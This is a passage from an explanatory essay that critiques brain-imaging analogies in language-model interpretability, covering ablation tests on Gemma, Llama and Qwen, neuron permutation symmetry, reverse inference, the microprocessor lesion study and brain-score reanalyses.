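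In the second case, Jeong compared the three models on factual, logical and creative prompts. Gemma's activity was spread evenly over its layers, Llama's was concentrated in the first two feed-forward layers, and Qwen's peaked in early feed-forward layers with more activity in the middle. Jeong reads these patterns as three strategies for processing information. But a large activation does not necessarily mean a lot of computation, and a few massive activations at the first token could make a layer look dominant. Jeong's activation map for Qwen peaked in feed-forward layers, but the corruption test found that attention in the first block was the most important component.

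Jeong sensibly infers from this case that whether Llama looks abnormally concentrated or Gemma abnormally diffuse depends on which model is the standard. The third case therefore compares Gemma with itself. Jeong took the attention and feed-forward parts of five layers, ten components in all, and separately zeroed each one, doubled it and replaced it with its average. None of the 30 changes altered the top prediction. Jeong concludes that no single component is a point of failure, but the test covered only ten of Gemma's 52 such components and a single prediction, "a".

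The fourth case compares each base model with its instruction-tuned version. Each model received 24 changes to eight components, except the base Gemma, whose 30 tests come from the third case.

| Model | Top word before tuning | Predictions changed | Top word after tuning | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | "a" (20.7%) | 0 of 30 | "Paris" (20.2%) | 8 of 24 |
| Llama | "Paris" (24.4%) | 4 of 24 | "Paris" (69.8%) | 2 of 24 |
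| Qwen | "Paris" (45.1%) | 3 of 24 | "Paris" (51.1%) | 3 of 24 |

Jeong concludes from this that tuning creates a fragile circuit for a fact if the base model had none, strengthens a weak circuit, and leaves a strong one unchanged. Jeong also claims that a scan of the base model can predict which of these will happen. But all six models had already been tuned and scanned when Jeong stated this rule, and three model families with one fact each are a very small sample. A real prediction would require scanning new base models and writing down the expected outcomes before tuning them.

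A simpler explanation for the Gemma result is also possible: the count of failures may measure how close the top two candidate tokens were rather than how fragile the circuit was. After tuning, some changes flipped the answer from "Paris" to a colon or other formatting. One of them altered the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, by only 0.042. A change that small could reverse the order if "Paris" had a probability of 20.2% and the colon 19.5%, since their logits would differ by $\ln(20.2/19.5)\approx 0.035$.

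Two weak points persisted after tuning. Removing Llama's first feed-forward layer changed the logit by −17.6 before tuning and −17.4 afterwards. Removing attention from Qwen's first block changed it by −18.3 before and −18.1 afterwards. Jeong calls these weaknesses architectural and says that training cannot remove them, but the results show only that one round of tuning did not. Initial training could have produced them instead. Training the same architecture again from different random weights would help show whether it did.

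Neural MRI takes a snapshot of a model. It can't show how the model behaves in deployment or why an operator's instructions change that behaviour, and Jeong does not claim that it can diagnose a model by itself.

### Exact readings and arbitrary positions

A brain scanner measures a delayed and noisy consequence of nerve activity. In one of the experiments discussed below, researchers showed every passage to each participant three times and averaged the scans. If the noise is independent between scans, averaging reduces its standard deviation to $1/\sqrt3$, or about 58%, of the single-scan value. Repeating a model's forward pass gives the same numbers apart from tiny rounding differences, so averaging doesn't help. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of texts and the analysis.

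To compare the two kinds of recording, researchers have to make the model's worse. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, first averaged each neuron's activations over all the tokens that a listener heard during one scan. They then applied a standard blood-flow curve $h$:

$$\tilde x(t)=\sum_{s\ge 0} h(s)\,x(t-s).$$

The result at time $t$ is a weighted sum of earlier activity, with the most weight on activity from a few seconds before. This loses most of the detail in the original recording, which had a separate value for each token.

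Control over the model is a greater advantage than exact readings. Neurologists who study stroke patients can't choose where the damage occurs, but a researcher with an open-weight model can change one neuron, restore it, and run the same text again. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that this far exceeds what biologists can do even with the simplest animals. When a brain recording makes no sense, researchers can blame a region they didn't record, but with a model they have all the data and may still not understand it.

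Position is where the comparison misleads most. The neurons inside a feed-forward layer have no natural order. If $P$ is a matrix that rearranges them, then

$$g(xW_{\text{in}}P)\,P^\top W_{\text{out}} = g(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}.$$

Swapping columns 12 and 700 of $W_{\text{in}}$ and rows 12 and 700 of $W_{\text{out}}$ leaves every output the same. BERT has 3,072 neurons in each of these layers, so the number of equivalent orders has more than 9,000 digits. Reordering the attention heads in a layer also leaves the outputs the same. Reordering the layers would change them, so the depth at which something appears in a picture is meaningful.

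Two neighbouring dots in a picture of a layer are close only because the software put them there. Neural MRI offers four layouts, called vertical, brain, network and radial. A bright patch at the side of the brain layout has no connection with the temporal lobe, and it moves when the user switches to the radial layout. Closeness is meaningful only if the tool places similar units together, as in topographic activation maps, and the legend should then include the similarity measure.

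A brain's layout comes from biology. Longer nerve fibres take up more space, use more energy and delay signals more, so cells that exchange many signals tend to lie near each other. In a matrix multiplication, every connection takes the same amount of computation.

This difference also explains why voxels are useful in brain scans. Neighbouring cells often respond to similar things, so averaging over them is informative. If 100 consecutive neurons in a model varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, their average would have a standard deviation of only 0.1, because most of the signal would cancel out. A tool that displays blocks of consecutively numbered neurons as if they were voxels would discard most of the information in the exact recording.

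### Reasoning backwards from a response

In 2006, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack criticized a common habit in his field, which he called reverse inference. For example, researchers find that a brain area responds when people feel fear. Other researchers then see the area respond during a different task and conclude that their participants were afraid. This argument is strong only if the area rarely responds to anything else.

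The same applies to a model. Suppose a region responds to 80% of texts about medicine and 40% of other texts, and 10% of all texts are about medicine. Of 1,000 texts, 100 are medical and 80 of those produce a response. So do 360 of the other 900. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{medicine}\mid\text{response})=\frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1+0.4\times0.9}=\frac{80}{440}\approx 0.18.$$

The region's response raises the probability that the text is about medicine from 10% to 18%. The text is still much more likely to be about something else, so "medicine region" would be a poor name.

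The mix of texts in a corpus can hide the problem. If half the texts are medical, a response in the same region means a 67% probability that the text is medical. Most demonstrations use equal numbers of documents per label, so their regions seem more informative than they would be on ordinary text. Selectivity matters just as much. If the region responded to only 2% of non-medical texts, the probability would be 82% even with one medical text in ten. Superposition, in which concepts share neurons, is a reason to expect many single neurons to be much less selective than that.

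Model researchers can measure both rates directly by running many thousands of ordinary texts and counting the responses, whereas neuroscientists have to estimate them from published experiments. Jeong nevertheless describes a test battery that raises an alert if factual recall activates layers 2 to 4 instead of the expected layers 8 to 11. The alert assumes that activity in the later layers indicates recall. In the scan of Gemma, the prompt asked for a fact but the model's top answer was "a", so the activity may not have reflected recall.

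### Three games on a microprocessor

Researchers can rarely check an analysis of the brain against a known answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied standard neuroscience methods to a device that engineers fully understand. They used the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors in a simulator. The study treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

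An earlier satire, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), imagines a neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers damaged with a hammer and finds that the ones without a picture have a broken video card. Jonas and Kording used a more precise method, disabling each transistor in turn and checking whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for only one or two games, so some looked like "Donkey Kong transistors". In fact, these transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that only some of the games needed.

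The other methods also found patterns without explaining the chip:

- Some transistors switched on more often at particular levels of screen brightness. The five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting the brightness, so reading their function from their responses would have been a false reverse inference.
- Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms much like those of a brain. They were by-products of the computation.
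- Granger causality tests whether the past of one signal improves the prediction of another. It correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, influence the accumulator, which collects results. For Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction.
- A reduction of all the activity to six components recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information.

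The last item is the closest to LLM-MRI, and it shows that a reduction can reveal something true without answering the main question. Jonas and Kording wanted the kind of explanation an engineering student learns, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from the registers to the unit that adds them.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" lists several limits of its own test. The simulator was too slow to play the games, so the recordings cover only the start of each. The dimensionality reduction was linear, while transistors are not. The paper also suggests that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one simple operation instead of running a whole game. This matters for language models because completing a chosen sentence is a much narrower task than answering thousands of benchmark questions.

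Neuroscientists disagreed about how much the result proves. When Jonas presented it at a workshop, some listeners said they had thought of the same idea before, and others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought the work expressed what most thoughtful people in the field already believed. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He argued that brains have many backup circuits and don't run separate software on fixed hardware.

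On these two points, a transformer is more like a brain than like the chip. It has considerable redundancy, and its behavior depends on weights learned in training, with no separate, readable program. A method's failure on the 6502 therefore doesn't prove that it will fail on BERT, but it does show that convincing patterns are no evidence of success. Anyone who recommends a method for language models should be able to name a system, however small, in which the method recovered a mechanism that researchers could confirm in another way.

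### The case for borrowing

Lindsay proposes artificial neural networks as a better test than the microprocessor. Their units add up weighted inputs and transform the sum, roughly as nerve cells do, and many work in parallel. A method that depends on these properties can therefore be tested fairly on a network. The researcher uses the method to form a hypothesis about how the network works, then alters the network to see whether the hypothesis correctly predicts the result. If it doesn't, the method has produced a plausible but inaccurate explanation.

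Jonas and Kording want to test analysis methods on systems whose workings are already known. Lindsay warns that people who know the answer may steer an analysis towards it, and that simple test systems favour methods that find simple mechanisms. These are good reasons to test predictions on trained networks, but a successful prediction doesn't show what the method missed. Comparing the method's results with a known design can show this. Researchers could first test a method on small networks with hand-built mechanisms, then on trained models.

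Studies of artificial networks have already corrected some habits in neuroscience. For decades, researchers paid special attention to cells that respond strongly to one kind of input. Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks in which strong selectivity in single units mattered much less for performance than expected, and sometimes went with worse performance. Another study examined a popular method that compares two networks by how similarly they arrange a set of inputs. It found that the results partly reflect features unrelated to what the networks compute.

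A later paper from Northeastern University, *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, repeats the argument that artificial networks would give the tools of neuroscience "a much-needed test". According to The Transmitter, Lindsay has since suggested merging the two fields under the name "neural systems understanding" and thinks neuroscience would benefit most.

These are reasons to try brain-imaging methods on models, but they don't show that the results can be trusted. A method's popularity in neuroscience doesn't validate it for BERT, since Lindsay argues that neuroscientists have too little evidence that their methods work on brains.

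Interpretability researchers could also borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's way of specifying what an explanation covers. He distinguished the problem a system solves, the steps it takes to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. A region map for fake and true news does not directly address any of these. A researcher would still need to find the steps that made the documents' activations similar.

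### Scores for similarity to the brain

Researchers also use model activations to predict human brain scans. They fit a linear regression from the model's activations for a sentence to each voxel's response to the same sentence. One version of the "brain score" is the $R^2$ of these predictions on sentences not used to fit the regression.

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 models in this way. GPT2-XL scored highest and, in one dataset, accounted for all the variation in the scans that was not noise. The researchers took this as a sign that the brain may also be trying to predict the next word. Untrained models also scored surprisingly well, which suggested that the transformer architecture itself might be brain-like.

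Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same data and found more mundane explanations. In the main dataset's two experiments, people read passages of three or four sentences. Earlier studies had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so both sets often contained sentences from the same passage. Brain activity changes slowly, so the response to one sentence is easy to predict from the responses to its neighbours. Feghhi and colleagues built artificial features that encoded only which sentences were near each other in a passage, with no information about language. These features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did.

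Keeping whole passages together almost reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. The early and late layers had done best with random assignment, but now the middle layers did best. GPT2-XL's score was only 0.03 in one experiment and 0.04 in the other.

A sentence's length and its position in the passage accounted for at least 98% of what the untrained model predicted. An untrained network can encode sentence length because its first feed-forward layer gives every token's vector a positive average. The researchers summed the vectors of all tokens in a sentence, so the total grew with the number of tokens. The same kind of pooling effect can make a region map separate long documents from short ones.

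The analysis of the trained model also included a vector for each content word that stayed the same in every context. Together with length and position, these vectors accounted for 81% of GPT2-XL's predictions in one experiment and 90% in the other. Meaning in context and sentence structure contributed a little more. On a second dataset, recorded with electrodes on the brain, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82%. On a third, in which people listened to stories, GPT2-XL predicted no better than chance.

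Feghhi and colleagues object to treating a high score as evidence that models and brains share mechanisms before anyone has tested the simple explanations. They do not conclude that the two have nothing in common. Their datasets are small, and they note that complex features might do relatively better with many hours of recordings per person.

Sun and colleagues, who published a few months later, looked for similarity in groups of neurons instead of whole layers. They used scans of 59 people listening to one story and recorded the feed-forward outputs of BERT and three generations of Llama. They summarized the neurons' activity over time in 64 patterns per model and linked each pattern to the brain areas whose activity it helped predict. Many patterns matched combinations of known brain networks, including the language network. The Llama models fit the scans better than BERT, and Sun and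 colleagues report that the brain-like organization became clearer as models improved.

The objection to brain scores still applies to finer groups. A pattern that only rises or falls as the story goes on could match a slow drift in the scans, and a pattern that tracks word frequency could match areas involved in hearing or language. Running the same analysis on an untrained Llama, and on simple counts of words and positions, would show how many of the 64 patterns depend on anything the model learned.
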